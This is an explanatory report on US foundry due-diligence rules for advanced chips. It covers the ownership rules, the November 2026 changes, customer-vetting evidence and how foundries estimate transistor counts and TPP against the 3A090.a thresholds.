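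If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip designer and another owns 25 percent, their combined 55 percent brings the designer under the rule. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership one company at a time. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a designer, the restrictions cover both, although the listed company's economic share in the designer is only 25 percent. A single listed shareholder with 49 percent does not trigger the rule, so selling a small stake could be enough to escape it.

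The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and estimated that it would receive 245 fewer license applications as a result. That number is small, but it excludes sales that companies would have abandoned without applying.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days before that, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extends it through 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will take effect again in January.

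The suspension leaves a smaller gap for advanced AI chips than it might seem, because US rules already require a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, whether or not anyone in the ownership chain is on the Entity List. The suspension matters more for ordinary chips on older nodes, where a connection with a listed company may be the only reason to refuse an order. A foundry that finds a listed owner still has good reason to investigate, and the vetting form treats a listed parent as a warning sign however small its stake.

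### Evidence from the sale of shell companies

There seems to be no published test of how well foundries vet their customers. *Global Shell Games*, published by Griffith University in September 2012, reports the closest large experiment, which tested firms that sell shell companies. Under international standards, those firms must also establish who their customers are.

The researchers invented 21 consultants from different countries and, under those names, emailed firms that sell companies to ask for one. They found the firms through web searches and sent 7,466 requests to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, almost half of them in the United States. Every email asked which identity documents the firm would need and gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as limiting liability, lowering taxes and keeping the consultant's affairs confidential. The researchers varied the rest of the message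 at random, so that some senders presented little risk and others showed obvious signs of corruption or terrorist financing. Because they also chose at random which firm received which message, they could attribute differences in the replies to the sender's profile.

Findley and colleagues found that 48 percent of the firms that replied broke the identification rules, and that 22 percent asked for no identity document at all. These figures exclude firms that ignored the message, some of which may have been avoiding a suspicious customer.

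The firms also reacted weakly to warning signs. They were less likely to answer a consultant who looked corrupt, but those that did answer were less likely to demand certified documents than when the sender looked harmless. Telling firms about the identification rules did not make them more likely to follow them, even when the message mentioned penalties. Offering extra money to ignore the rules sharply reduced the demand for certified documents.

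Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes how a journalist from the US broadcaster NPR bought one company in Belize and another in Delaware. The Belize firm checked the journalist's identity, but the Delaware firm asked no questions. Halden's fund in the British Virgin Islands might therefore be easier to trace than an owner in Delaware, although many compliance officers would worry more about the fund.

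The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with more than 6,000 firms. Many countries had tightened their laws by then, but *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary results that show no apparent improvement and suggest compliance may even have declined. It also quotes the president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, complaining that most supervisors and compliance officers take a "tick-box approach" and neglect the real risks.

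The percentages do not carry over to foundries. A firm that sells a company for a few hundred dollars may never hear from the buyer again, whereas a foundry's engineers work with a customer's engineers for months. The foundry has far more chances to notice something odd, and a violation can cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. But it also loses much more revenue if it turns a customer away, and in the experiment money weakened the checks.

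Several countries that regulate the sellers had nearly perfect records in the first experiment, which suggests that such checks can work when someone supervises the people doing them. If the same is true of foundries, BIS would do more good by inspecting completed forms and asking for the evidence behind them than by adding questions. A government could also test foundries by sending them invented customers, as the researchers did with the sellers. The test would be cheap up to the first serious technical meeting, after which the invented company would need a believable chip.

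### TSMC's closer checks

TSMC has reportedly gone beyond the questions on the form. On 20 November 2026, the day after the new US rule took effect, two people familiar with TSMC's guidance described it to Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times. TSMC told Reuters only that it was aware of the rule and would comply as applicable.

According to the two people, the guidance calls for closer scrutiny of customers' operating locations, owners, packaging companies and shipping routes. It also covers orders placed through overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. Some of these places are allied countries, where an intermediary would attract the least suspicion.

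These checks address several of the form's weaknesses. Checking where a company operates may reveal that a designer registered in Singapore has all its engineers in Shanghai. Checking major shareholders can expose an influential investor that is not a parent company, although it is not public how large a stake TSMC considers major. Vetting the intermediary's client as well as the intermediary would help with design-service companies, if TSMC insists on learning who the client is.

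The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires foreign foundries, data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other D:5 countries. The bureau attaches this duty to a new control on data centers that rent computing power to companies from those countries, so a foundry may need to learn about the data center that will use a chip as well as the company that ordered it.

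Checking packaging and shipping lets the foundry compare the customer's account with someone else's. The foundry can ask the packaging house whether it expects the wafers, what it will build from them and where it will send the result. An answer that differs from the customer's is a strong reason to stop. But if the packaging house delivers to a distributor, the foundry may learn only the distributor's name, and the distributor may not yet know who will buy the chips.

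## Deciding whether a chip needs a license

Once a foundry has accepted a customer, it has to decide whether US law lets it ship that customer's chip. It first classifies the chip, which for an advanced processor mostly means deciding whether it belongs in category 3A090.a. It then checks whether a chip in that category needs a license for the destination and buyer. Foundries in Taiwan and South Korea follow the same steps as American ones, because US rules apply to chips that foreign factories make with US technology.

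In principle, a chip's classification depends on its total processing performance and performance density. A foundry can rarely measure either, so BIS has given foundries simpler tests based on what they can observe. It has changed those tests twice since 2023.

### The 2023 red flag

In October 2023 BIS published a set of red flags to help foundries spot customers who understate a chip's performance. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry had to treat any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as very likely to need a license, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. Nvidia's A100, which has 54 billion transistors and HBM, is just above the transistor threshold.

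Red Flag 19 did not help foundries check what customers told them about chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that such chips could still meet the performance threshold. Both estimates of the Huawei die's transistor count, about 27 billion and 44 billion, are under 50 billion, so an accurate count would not have raised the flag for a single-die Ascend 910B. The two-die 910C, with a reported 53 billion transistors, would have raised it, but only if the foundry knew that two dies were going into one package.

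### The presumption of January 2025

Under the earlier red flag, a foundry could believe its customer unless something looked wrong. Since January 2025, the foundry due-diligence rule has required it to assume that an advanced logic chip is controlled until someone the US government trusts provides evidence that it is not.

The presumption described in the first section covers logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. The transistor test matters because node names are loose commercial labels. Intel, for example, introduced non-planar transistors on a process it called 22 nm. At TSMC, the two tests cover the same chips, because its 16 nm process is non-planar and its 28 nm process is planar.

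The foundry must presume that the chip meets the 3A090.a thresholds and is "designed or marketed for datacenters". The second part of this presumption removes the exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not meant for data centers. A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must treat even a television chip as a powerful accelerator.

Only foundries and packaging houses have to make this presumption. A distributor that later resells the same television chip can classify it by its actual performance, so the chip may need a license when the foundry ships it but not when the distributor does. The difference exists because the rule is aimed at the stage where a buyer could obtain a new design in bulk by describing it falsely.

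BIS expected the rule to add only 375 license applications a year. The presumption covers most modern processors, so BIS must have expected foundries to overcome it for nearly all of them.

### Overcoming the presumption

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry could overcome the presumption with a statement from any of three sources.

| Who makes the statement | What the statement says | Main condition |
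|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized" |
| Foundry | The finished package has fewer transistors than the limit | The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries |
| Packaging house | The finished package has fewer transistors than the limit | BIS has approved the packaging house |

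The foundry may not rely on statements from anyone else, including the end user. A designer without approved or authorized status could still have its chip made, but its datasheet had no legal effect, so someone had to count the transistors.

If a chip's real performance puts it in 3A090.a, it remains controlled even after the presumption is overcome. A foundry that knows this must still get a license where one is required.

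BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies. Most are large American firms such as Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but the list also includes Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, Germany's Infineon and Japan's Sony. There are 24 approved packaging houses, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also run foundries. A committee of US agencies decides who joins either list. It considers a company's compliance record, ownership, headquarters and history of buying advanced chips, and whether the company can prevent diversion. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country cannot join, because BIS thinks it might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries.

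Authorized status, the temporary alternative to approval, covers companies headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. A company doesn't qualify if it is located in a D:5 country or has its ultimate parent there. In return for the status, the designer has to give the foundry the information for the foundry's vetting form and quarterly reports to BIS.

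This part of the rule relies heavily on trust, because an authorized designer's own statement of performance overcomes the presumption, even for a large die with HBM beside it. BIS argues that companies in these places are generally less likely to lie about their chips, and it uses the quarterly reports to monitor them. The Sophgo case doesn't test that argument, because a designer based in China could not have been authorized. A design-service company in Taiwan could be authorized, and a buyer who hid behind one would benefit from that company's status.

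### The transistor limits

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, counted across all the dies in the finished package. A higher limit applies to packages without HBM:

- 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027
- 40 billion for shipments completed in 2029 or later

The text, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) republished with a correction in February 2025, does not mention 2028. Taken literally, it would raise the limit to 35 billion transistors for a year, lower it back to 30 billion and then raise it to 40 billion. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028. Under another paragraph of the same note, foundries would apparently have to presume that chips *below* the limits are controlled, which contradicts the paragraphs on transistor counts. The rule makes sense only if "below" is a mistake for "at or above".

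A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count from the die's area, or from the layout file in close cases. At about 90 million transistors per square millimeter, a 7 nm die reaches the limit of 30 billion at roughly 333 square millimeters. TSMC's 16 nm process fits about 29 million per square millimeter, so a die would need more than 1,000 square millimeters to reach the limit. Standard lithography machines cannot print a pattern larger than 858 square millimeters in one exposure. Almost any single-die chip at 16 nm could therefore pass on its transistor count alone.

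Some real accelerators also fall under the transistor limit. Suppose a designer shrinks Huawei's 910B die from 666 to 330 square millimeters and keeps the same performance per square millimeter. The estimated transistor count would be 29.7 billion, just under the limit. The chip would have a TPP of about 2,500 and a performance density of about 7.7, which would put it in 3A090.a if it were meant for data centers. Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry could have overcome the presumption for this chip by packaging it and attesting to the count.

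### Why BIS chose to count transistors

BIS preferred to rely on the node and the transistor count rather than require foundries to work out a chip's performance from its design, because the node and count are easier to verify and contracts may bar a foundry from analyzing design files.

In comments on earlier rules, many companies asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the thresholds, and BIS responded with what it called "objective, bright-line rules". Two foundries that count the transistors on the same die should get nearly the same answer, but their engineers could disagree about how fast an unfamiliar circuit would run. A clear limit also protects a compliance officer who wants to refuse a profitable order.

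A transistor count measures a chip's size but is a poor guide to what it computes. Processors for laptops and network switches can exceed 30 billion transistors without being AI accelerators, while the shrunken Huawei die, which is an AI accelerator, does not exceed that number. BIS addressed the first problem by accepting performance statements from designers it trusts. It left the second largely unresolved until November 2026, when it stopped accepting transistor counts for designers from certain countries.

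### Deadlines and enforcement in 2026

In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the application deadline for authorized designers to 31 December to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

After the deadline, authorized status lasts only 180 days from the day the designer applied. A company that applies on 31 December keeps its status until 29 June 2027. Read literally, the rule would leave designers that applied promptly worse off than those that delayed. A company that applied in May 2026 and is still waiting would lose its status as soon as the deadline passes, because its 180 days ran out in November.

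It is also unclear whether a company can apply after 2026. BIS's April notice says that applications "must be received by December 31, 2026". But the law firm ArentFox Schiff described the original rule as covering any eligible designer that had applied within the past 180 days. On that reading, a start-up founded in 2027 could still be authorized for six months after applying.

In August 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, urged the administration to enforce the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes the stated aim as ensuring that "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers". His request suggests he doubted that BIS was enforcing the rule, and BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty under it by then.

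The foundry rule's future had been uncertain for other reasons. The Biden administration issued it within days of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, but it kept the foundry rule and made it stricter.

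### What changed in November 2026

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is mainly about data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and its press release does not mention foundries. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), which also discusses it only as a measure on remote access.

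For foundries, the main change is that transistor counts no longer overcome the presumption for many designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), from the Korean trade paper ETNews, explains that a count from the foundry or an approved packaging house no longer works if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a listed country. The listed countries are those in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Groups D:1 and D:4 include Vietnam and Saudi Arabia as well as China and Russia. For these designers, only a performance statement from an approved or authorized designer can still overcome the presumption.

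A Chinese designer cannot be approved or authorized, so it has no way left to overcome the presumption. A Singaporean designer with no Chinese parent can apply for approval, but it can't be authorized because Singapore is in neither Group A:1 nor A:5.

| Designer | Does its own performance statement count? | Does a transistor count help? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by BIS | Yes | Rarely needed |
| Authorized, such as a Dutch or South Korean company | Yes, while the status lasts | Yes |
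| Neither approved nor authorized, with no link to a listed country | No | Yes |
| Singaporean, Malaysian, Indonesian, Thai or Brazilian, or from a D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5 | Only if BIS approves the designer | No, since 19 November 2026 |
| Headquartered or ultimately owned in China or another D:5 country | No | No, since 19 November 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. ETNews describes the scheme that BIS wanted to stop. A Chinese investor sets up a front company in Southeast Asia, which divides a design so that each part stays below the transistor limit and orders the parts from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. Under the new rule, a low transistor count no longer helps the front company, which would have to persuade BIS to approve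 it.

That closes the gap for the shrunken Huawei die if the foundry correctly identifies the designer's location and ultimate parent. A false answer about either now helps the buyer more. A foundry that mistakes a Chinese-owned company for a Dutch one might still catch a large accelerator by counting its transistors, as it could before November, but for a smaller accelerator the outcome now depends entirely on who the foundry thinks the designer is.

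The same rule changed which shipments need a license. Now that the worldwide requirement is gone, a 3A090.a chip needs a license if it is going to a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or to one of the five added countries. BIS exempts chips going to those five countries if the recipient is a company with US headquarters or a US parent, subject to reporting. A chip also needs a license, whatever its destination, if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

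### Suspended orders at TSMC and Samsung

On the day the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. TSMC's new guidance also halts affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US license, according to the two people who described it to Reuters in the report carried by The Straits Times.

According to those people, TSMC will generally limit affected Chinese designers to its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging, which joins dies and memory closely together. The presumption does not cover planar 28 nm chips, so these conditions are stricter than it requires. They still make sense for a cautious foundry, because a chip on an older node is controlled if its TPP reaches 4,800, and a designer could try to meet that threshold by combining several large dies in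 one package.

Another source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify how they had arranged it. One possible explanation is that TSMC packaged chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors and attested to the count itself. If so, the new rule has closed a route that Chinese AI companies were using.

A Chinese designer can still apply for a license, though its chances are uncertain. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some commercially available chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A Chinese design that has not had its first production run is not yet commercially available, so it seems unlikely to benefit from this change.

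### Objections from industry

Much of the burden falls on chips unrelated to AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points out that 16 nm and 14 nm are decade-old nodes and that the rule threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A Chinese television chip at 16 nm would usually have only a few billion transistors and could previously pass easily on that count, but its designer now needs a license.

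BIS could have kept the transistor count for very small chips. A limit of 5 billion transistors, for example, would exempt many chips for televisions and cars, and a 7 nm die below it would measure at most about 56 square millimeters. An accelerator that small, built like Huawei's, would have a TPP of about 430, far below the 1,600 needed for 3A090.a. A buyer could combine many such dies in one package. The existing rule counts every die in the package, but an exemption would again rely on knowing what happens at the packaging house, which a determined buyer may conceal.

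ETNews reports that small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor count, and that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging houses may lose business because of the change. Six companies on BIS's list of approved packaging houses are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Their approval is worth less now that their counts no longer help customers from the listed countries.

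US chip companies have interests on both sides of the presumption. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which commented on the original rule in March 2025 (SIA 2025), represents more than 99 percent of the US industry by revenue. Its members include companies that fabricate and package chips, which must do the checking, and designers, some of which must show that their chips are harmless. Its largest designers are already approved, so delays in approving new companies would mostly hurt smaller competitors.

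Companies can still ask BIS to change the November rule. Morrison Foerster gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments, but the rule applies in the meantime.

### Taiwan's own controls

A foundry in Taiwan must also follow Taiwanese law. The Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", and the control list largely follows the European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Taiwan also keeps a list of restricted organizations. It added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, and Taiwanese companies have needed government permission to supply either since then.

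Huawei was not on Taiwan's list when TSMC made the dies found in Huawei's processors. Listing it earlier might not have helped, because TSMC's customer was apparently Sophgo. Taiwan appears to have no equivalent of the US presumption, so a foundry can check a buyer it has identified against Taiwan's list, but the list gives it no reason to suspect a large 7 nm die. A Taiwanese permit does not replace a US license, so a foundry may need both.

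The November rule also gives Taiwan and other governments a reason to supervise their own companies more closely. BIS says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or Entity List designations for the companies involved.

### Three sample orders

These invented orders show how the test works in December 2026.

**A Dutch camera chip.** Halden Vision, the invented company from the previous section, orders a 7 nm processor for traffic cameras. Suppose the foundry has established that European pension funds own the company. The die measures 120 square millimeters and has no HBM, and an approved packaging house in Taiwan will package it.

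The 7 nm node triggers the presumption. Halden is an authorized designer until 31 December if it agrees to the reporting requirements, so its own statement of the chip's performance is enough to overcome the presumption. The packaging house could also attest to the transistor count, estimated from the chip's area at about 11 billion. With that attestation, the foundry can keep shipping the chip without a license in 2027 even if Halden never applies for approval.

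If Halden's ultimate parent turns out to be in China, then Halden was never authorized. The foundry must presume that the same camera chip is a data-center accelerator, whatever its transistor count, and apply for a license.

A designer in Shenzhen orders a 16 nm television chip of 60 square millimeters, with about 1.7 billion transistors. Until 18 November, TSMC could have packaged the chip, attested to its transistor count and shipped it. Now the designer must get a license or redesign the chip for 28 nm, where the presumption doesn't apply. A 28 nm version would probably be larger and use more power, and the designer would have to pay for new masks.

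Suppose a South Korean start-up orders a 5 nm AI accelerator with HBM and states that its TPP is 8,000. The foundry does not need to try to rebut the presumption that the chip falls under 3A090.a, because the designer admits that it does. The foundry completes the vetting form, reports the sale to BIS and then checks whether the chip's destination means it needs a license.

Finished chips for a Korean company's data center in Seoul need no license under the destination rules. The same chips need one if they are for a Singaporean company in Singapore, but not if they are for an American company's data center there and the exporter meets the reporting requirements. If the start-up wants the dies packaged in Malaysia, the foundry may be able to use License Exception ACM, which covers production by private companies outside the D:5 countries. BIS kept that exception in November. Under the January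 2025 rule, the exception covers 3A090.a chips only from approved or authorized designers.

The foundry also has to ask who will use the data center. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a license anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered or ultimately owned in Macau or a D:5 country. At 8,000 TPP each, 1,501 of these accelerators would put even the data center in Seoul over that threshold if they all served such companies.

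## Estimating transistor count and computing power

A foundry can check a die against the 30 billion transistor limit by estimating the count from the die's area or by taking it from the layout file. The two methods can give quite different counts for the same die. Neither measures how fast the chip computes, which depends on the number, width and clock speed of its multipliers.

### Density times area

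A foundry knows the transistor density of its own processes. Outsiders estimate it by measuring standard cells, the ready-made gates that design software combines to build a chip's logic.

Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains the usual formula, which Mark Bohr of Intel promoted. It uses two cells: a NAND gate with four transistors and a scan flip-flop, a storage element with 32. WikiChip gives the weights as 60 percent and 40 percent:

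density = 0.6 × (4 ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (32 ÷ flip-flop area)

On TSMC's 7 nm process, the densest cells are 240 nm high, and neighboring transistor gates are 57 nm apart. The NAND gate is four of these spacings wide and the flip-flop is 20, so their areas are 0.0547 and 0.2736 square micrometers. The formula combines their transistor densities as 0.6 × 73.1 + 0.4 × 117.0, or 90.6 million transistors per square millimeter.

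Real chips rarely reach that density. Designers spread out the fastest regions so that they don't overheat, and they use larger cells where they need speed. Analog circuits, such as those that drive external connections, also take up room. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that the area estimate may be well above the true count, reasoning that if a die's estimate is under the limit, its true count must be too.

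The size of the error depends on the kind of chip. Apple's A14 phone processor has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimeters of TSMC's 5 nm silicon, and the area estimate is 12.1 billion, or 3 percent too high. For Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators, the estimates are about 75 billion and 112 billion, while the true counts are 54 billion and 80 billion. These estimates are about 40 percent too high, but overestimating is more cautious than underestimating.

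The formula can also underestimate the transistor count because it leaves out SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for caches, which is much denser than logic. By WikiChip's figures, Intel's 10 nm process fits about 100.8 million logic transistors on a square millimeter, but its six-transistor SRAM cell measures 0.0312 square micrometers, which works out to 192 million transistors per square millimeter. AMD's second-generation stacked cache die, which is nearly all SRAM, has 4.7 billion transistors on 36 square millimeters of 7 nm silicon, but the formula gives only 3.3 billion. Some accelerators carry hundreds of megabytes of SRAM, so an estimate just under 30 billion is weaker evidence that a chip is below that threshold than BIS assumes.

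A node can also have several transistor densities, depending on the cells used. For TSMC's N3E, a 3 nm process, WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) calculates 215.6 million transistors per square millimeter with the smallest cells, 182.5 million with faster ones and 124 million with the fastest. The estimate for a 200-square-millimeter die could therefore be 43 billion, 36.5 billion or 25 billion transistors. BIS's wording suggests using the densest cells, but the rule doesn't state this explicitly.

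Published transistor densities can also be wrong. TechPowerUp's *TSMC N5P 5nm Node Offers 84-87% Transistor Density Gain* (2020) reported an early estimate of 171.3 million transistors per square millimeter for a version of TSMC's 5 nm process. Angstronomics later measured the cells in microscope images of an Apple processor and got 137.6 million. A packaging house that still used the older number would overstate the transistor count of every 5 nm die by about a quarter.

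### Counting from the layout file

For close cases, BIS allows the foundry to count transistors in the GDS file with the standard verification tools that compare a layout with its schematic. A transistor exists wherever a gate shape crosses a strip of active silicon, so the software can find every transistor without the customer's schematic. It counts the crossings inside each cell and multiplies by the number of times the layout uses that cell.

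The count still depends on what the software treats as a transistor. Designers often draw a strong inverter with two gate strips side by side, which a tool may report as one wide transistor or as two. They also add dummy transistors, which do nothing electrically but help keep etching and polishing even across the die. A GlobalFoundries design manual recommends that designers draw dummy patterns themselves where a layout is too sparse, so the file the foundry receives may already contain some filler.

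The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to exclude dummy transistors explicitly. The rule's technical note calls for a count of "both active and passive" transistors and doesn't define "passive".

The definition of a transistor could greatly affect the count at 5 nm. According to Angstronomics, TSMC separates neighboring cells on that process with a dummy gate across unbroken silicon, wired so that it never switches on. Software that looks only at shapes would count each dummy gate as two more transistors. This would add 50 percent to the count for a four-transistor NAND gate, but only 6 percent for a 32-transistor flip-flop.

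Counting the transistors in the layout file usually favors the customer because it gives a lower number than estimating from die area. For a 7 nm die of 400 square millimeters, the area estimate is 36 billion transistors, but the file will contain about 26 billion if they are as widely spaced as the A100's. At that spacing, any die between 331 and 457 square millimeters fails on the area estimate but passes on the file count.

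A 450-square-millimeter die with the A100's performance per square millimeter would have a TPP of about 2,700 and a performance density of 6.0, enough to put it in the most tightly controlled category if the chip is meant for data centers. Huawei's original Ascend 910 had a compute die of about this size, although its package also contained an input-output die that would have added to the transistor count. The more accurate method lets larger accelerators through because BIS applies the same limit to both estimates.

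### The die area that reaches 30 billion

The table uses the densities above. For 16 nm, it relies on TSMC's statement that its 7 nm process has three times the logic density of its 16 nm process.

| TSMC node | Density (million per mm²) | Area that reaches 30 billion | Share of the largest single exposure (858 mm²) | Estimate for a die of 858 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 30.2 | 993 mm² | 116% | 26 billion |
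| 7 nm | 90.6 | 331 mm² | 39% | 78 billion |
| 5 nm | 137.6 | 218 mm² | 25% | 118 billion |
| 3 nm, densest cells | 215.6 | 139 mm² | 16% | 185 billion |
| 3 nm, fastest cells | 124.0 | 242 mm² | 28% | 106 billion |

A single die can't reach the limit of 30 billion transistors on TSMC's 16 nm process, but it can on some other processes in the same class. WikiChip lists Intel's 14 nm process at 44.7 million transistors per square millimeter, so a die of 672 square millimeters would reach the limit.

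On newer nodes, the limit applies to smaller chips. At 3 nm, a chip reaches it at 139 square millimeters, which is not much larger than a phone processor. Apple's phone processors grew from 11.8 billion transistors in 2020 to 19 billion in 2023, and the same rate of growth would bring them to about 30 billion in 2026. BIS partly allowed for this by raising the limit in later years for packages without HBM.

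The limit covers the whole package, so the areas of its dies are added together. Two 16 nm dies of 500 square millimeters each reach the limit, as do ten 3 nm dies of 14 square millimeters each. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* describes AMD's MI455X accelerator as having 320 billion transistors across 12 logic dies. That averages 27 billion per die, so a foundry that checked an average die alone would find it under the limit.

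### From multipliers to TPP

To estimate computing power, a foundry would have to find the multipliers in the circuit, which is a separate problem. Suppose it has found them. A TPP of 4,800 at 16 bits requires 4,800 ÷ (2 × 16) = 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. If each unit completes one per clock cycle at 1.5 GHz, the chip needs 100,000 units. Other clock speeds and bit lengths change that number considerably:

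| Bit length | Units needed at 1.0 GHz | At 1.5 GHz | At 2.0 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| 16 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 32 | 75,000 | 50,000 | 37,500 |

The A100 can do 110,592 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per cycle. At 1.41 GHz, that gives 156 trillion per second and a TPP of 4,990. The Ascend 910 can do 131,072 per cycle, but it runs at about 1 GHz, so its TPP is lower. An inspector who counted only multipliers would wrongly rank the Ascend 910 above the A100.

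Engineers can calculate a circuit's maximum clock speed by adding up the delays along its slowest path. The result depends on voltage and temperature, and a customer could declare a lower speed, then run the chip faster after delivery. For example, a chip with 120,000 16-bit units has a TPP of 3,840 at 1.0 GHz and 5,760 at 1.5 GHz.

Bit length is hard to determine from the multipliers alone. Many accelerators use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores a number as a sign, an exponent and a few significant digits. The multiplier handles only the significant digits, which take up eight bits, counting one that the format leaves implicit. An 8-bit integer unit needs a multiplier of about the same size, but its TPP is half as large because the formula uses the full length of the input. The bfloat16 unit differs in its surrounding circuits, which add the exponents and line up the results.

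Together, these uncertainties are large. If an inspector finds 200,000 eight-bit multipliers and knows only that the clock is between 1.0 and 1.8 GHz, the TPP could be anywhere from 3,200 to 11,520.

A chip may also leave the factory with some of its circuits disabled. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under the 2023 rules, uses the same die design as the H100 but has a TPP of about 2,370, compared with about 15,800 for the H100. A foundry looking at the layout would see the more powerful chip and would have to take the customer's word that the disabled circuits will stay off.

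### Transistor count as a proxy for AI capability

BIS says that a package under the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. The table gives a rough test of that claim by applying the basic 30 billion limit to the transistor counts companies have published for their chips and comparing the results with category 3A090.a. The TPP figures for the server and phone processors are estimates based on their arithmetic units.

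| Chip | Type | Transistors (billions) | HBM | TPP | In 3A090.a? | Result of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Data-center accelerator | 80 | Yes | 15,800 | Yes | True alarm |
| Nvidia A100 | Data-center accelerator | 54 | Yes | 4,990 | Yes | True alarm |
| Nvidia L4 | Data-center accelerator | 36 | No | 1,940 | Yes, by density | True alarm |
| Google TPU v4 | Data-center accelerator | 22 | Yes | 4,400 | Yes, by density | Missed |
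| Groq LPU, first generation | Data-center accelerator | 27 | No | 6,000 | Yes | Missed |
| Nvidia H20 | Data-center accelerator | 80 | Yes | 2,370 | No | False alarm |
| AMD EPYC 9654 | Server CPU | 90 | No | About 350 | No | False alarm |
| Alibaba Yitian 710 | Server CPU | 60 | No | About 400 | No | False alarm |
| Apple A16 | Phone processor | 16 | No | About 300 | No | Correct pass |
| Bitcoin miner, 25 mm² at 5 nm | Mining chip | About 3 | No | 0 | No | Correct pass |

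Ten hand-picked chips can't establish an error rate, but they include both misses and false alarms. The Groq chip is the clearest miss, a single 14 nm die of 725 square millimeters with a TPP well above 4,800. Google's chip is a closer call. Its die is just under 600 square millimeters, which would give an area estimate of about 54 billion transistors, so it would be flagged on area but pass on its published transistor count.

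BIS is probably right about a chip picked at random, since most chips under the limit are for phones, cars and televisions. But a buyer who wants to evade the rule can choose a design that stays under the limit. The H100, the TPU v4 and the Groq chip all have roughly 200 TPP per billion transistors, although their nodes range from 14 nm to 5 nm. At that ratio, a chip just under the limit would have a TPP of nearly 6,000, and one with 24 billion transistors would reach 4,800.

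A lower limit would catch more accelerators, but also more phone chips. At a TPP of 200 per billion transistors, a chip needs only 8 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600, which is enough for 3A090.a if the die is small and the chip is meant for data centers. The A16, a phone chip, has twice that many transistors. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be used to train AI models. An efficient accelerator with 10 billion transistors could have a TPP of 2,000, though in practice it would have somewhat less because memory connections and other fixed circuits take up a larger share of a small chip.

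Server CPUs cause false alarms because they use their transistors for caches and for circuits that keep many different programs running quickly. AMD's EPYC has more transistors than the H100 but about one forty-fifth of its TPP. The alarm has little effect on an approved designer such as AMD, but a foundry would need a license to ship a new CPU of this size to Alibaba, a Chinese company.

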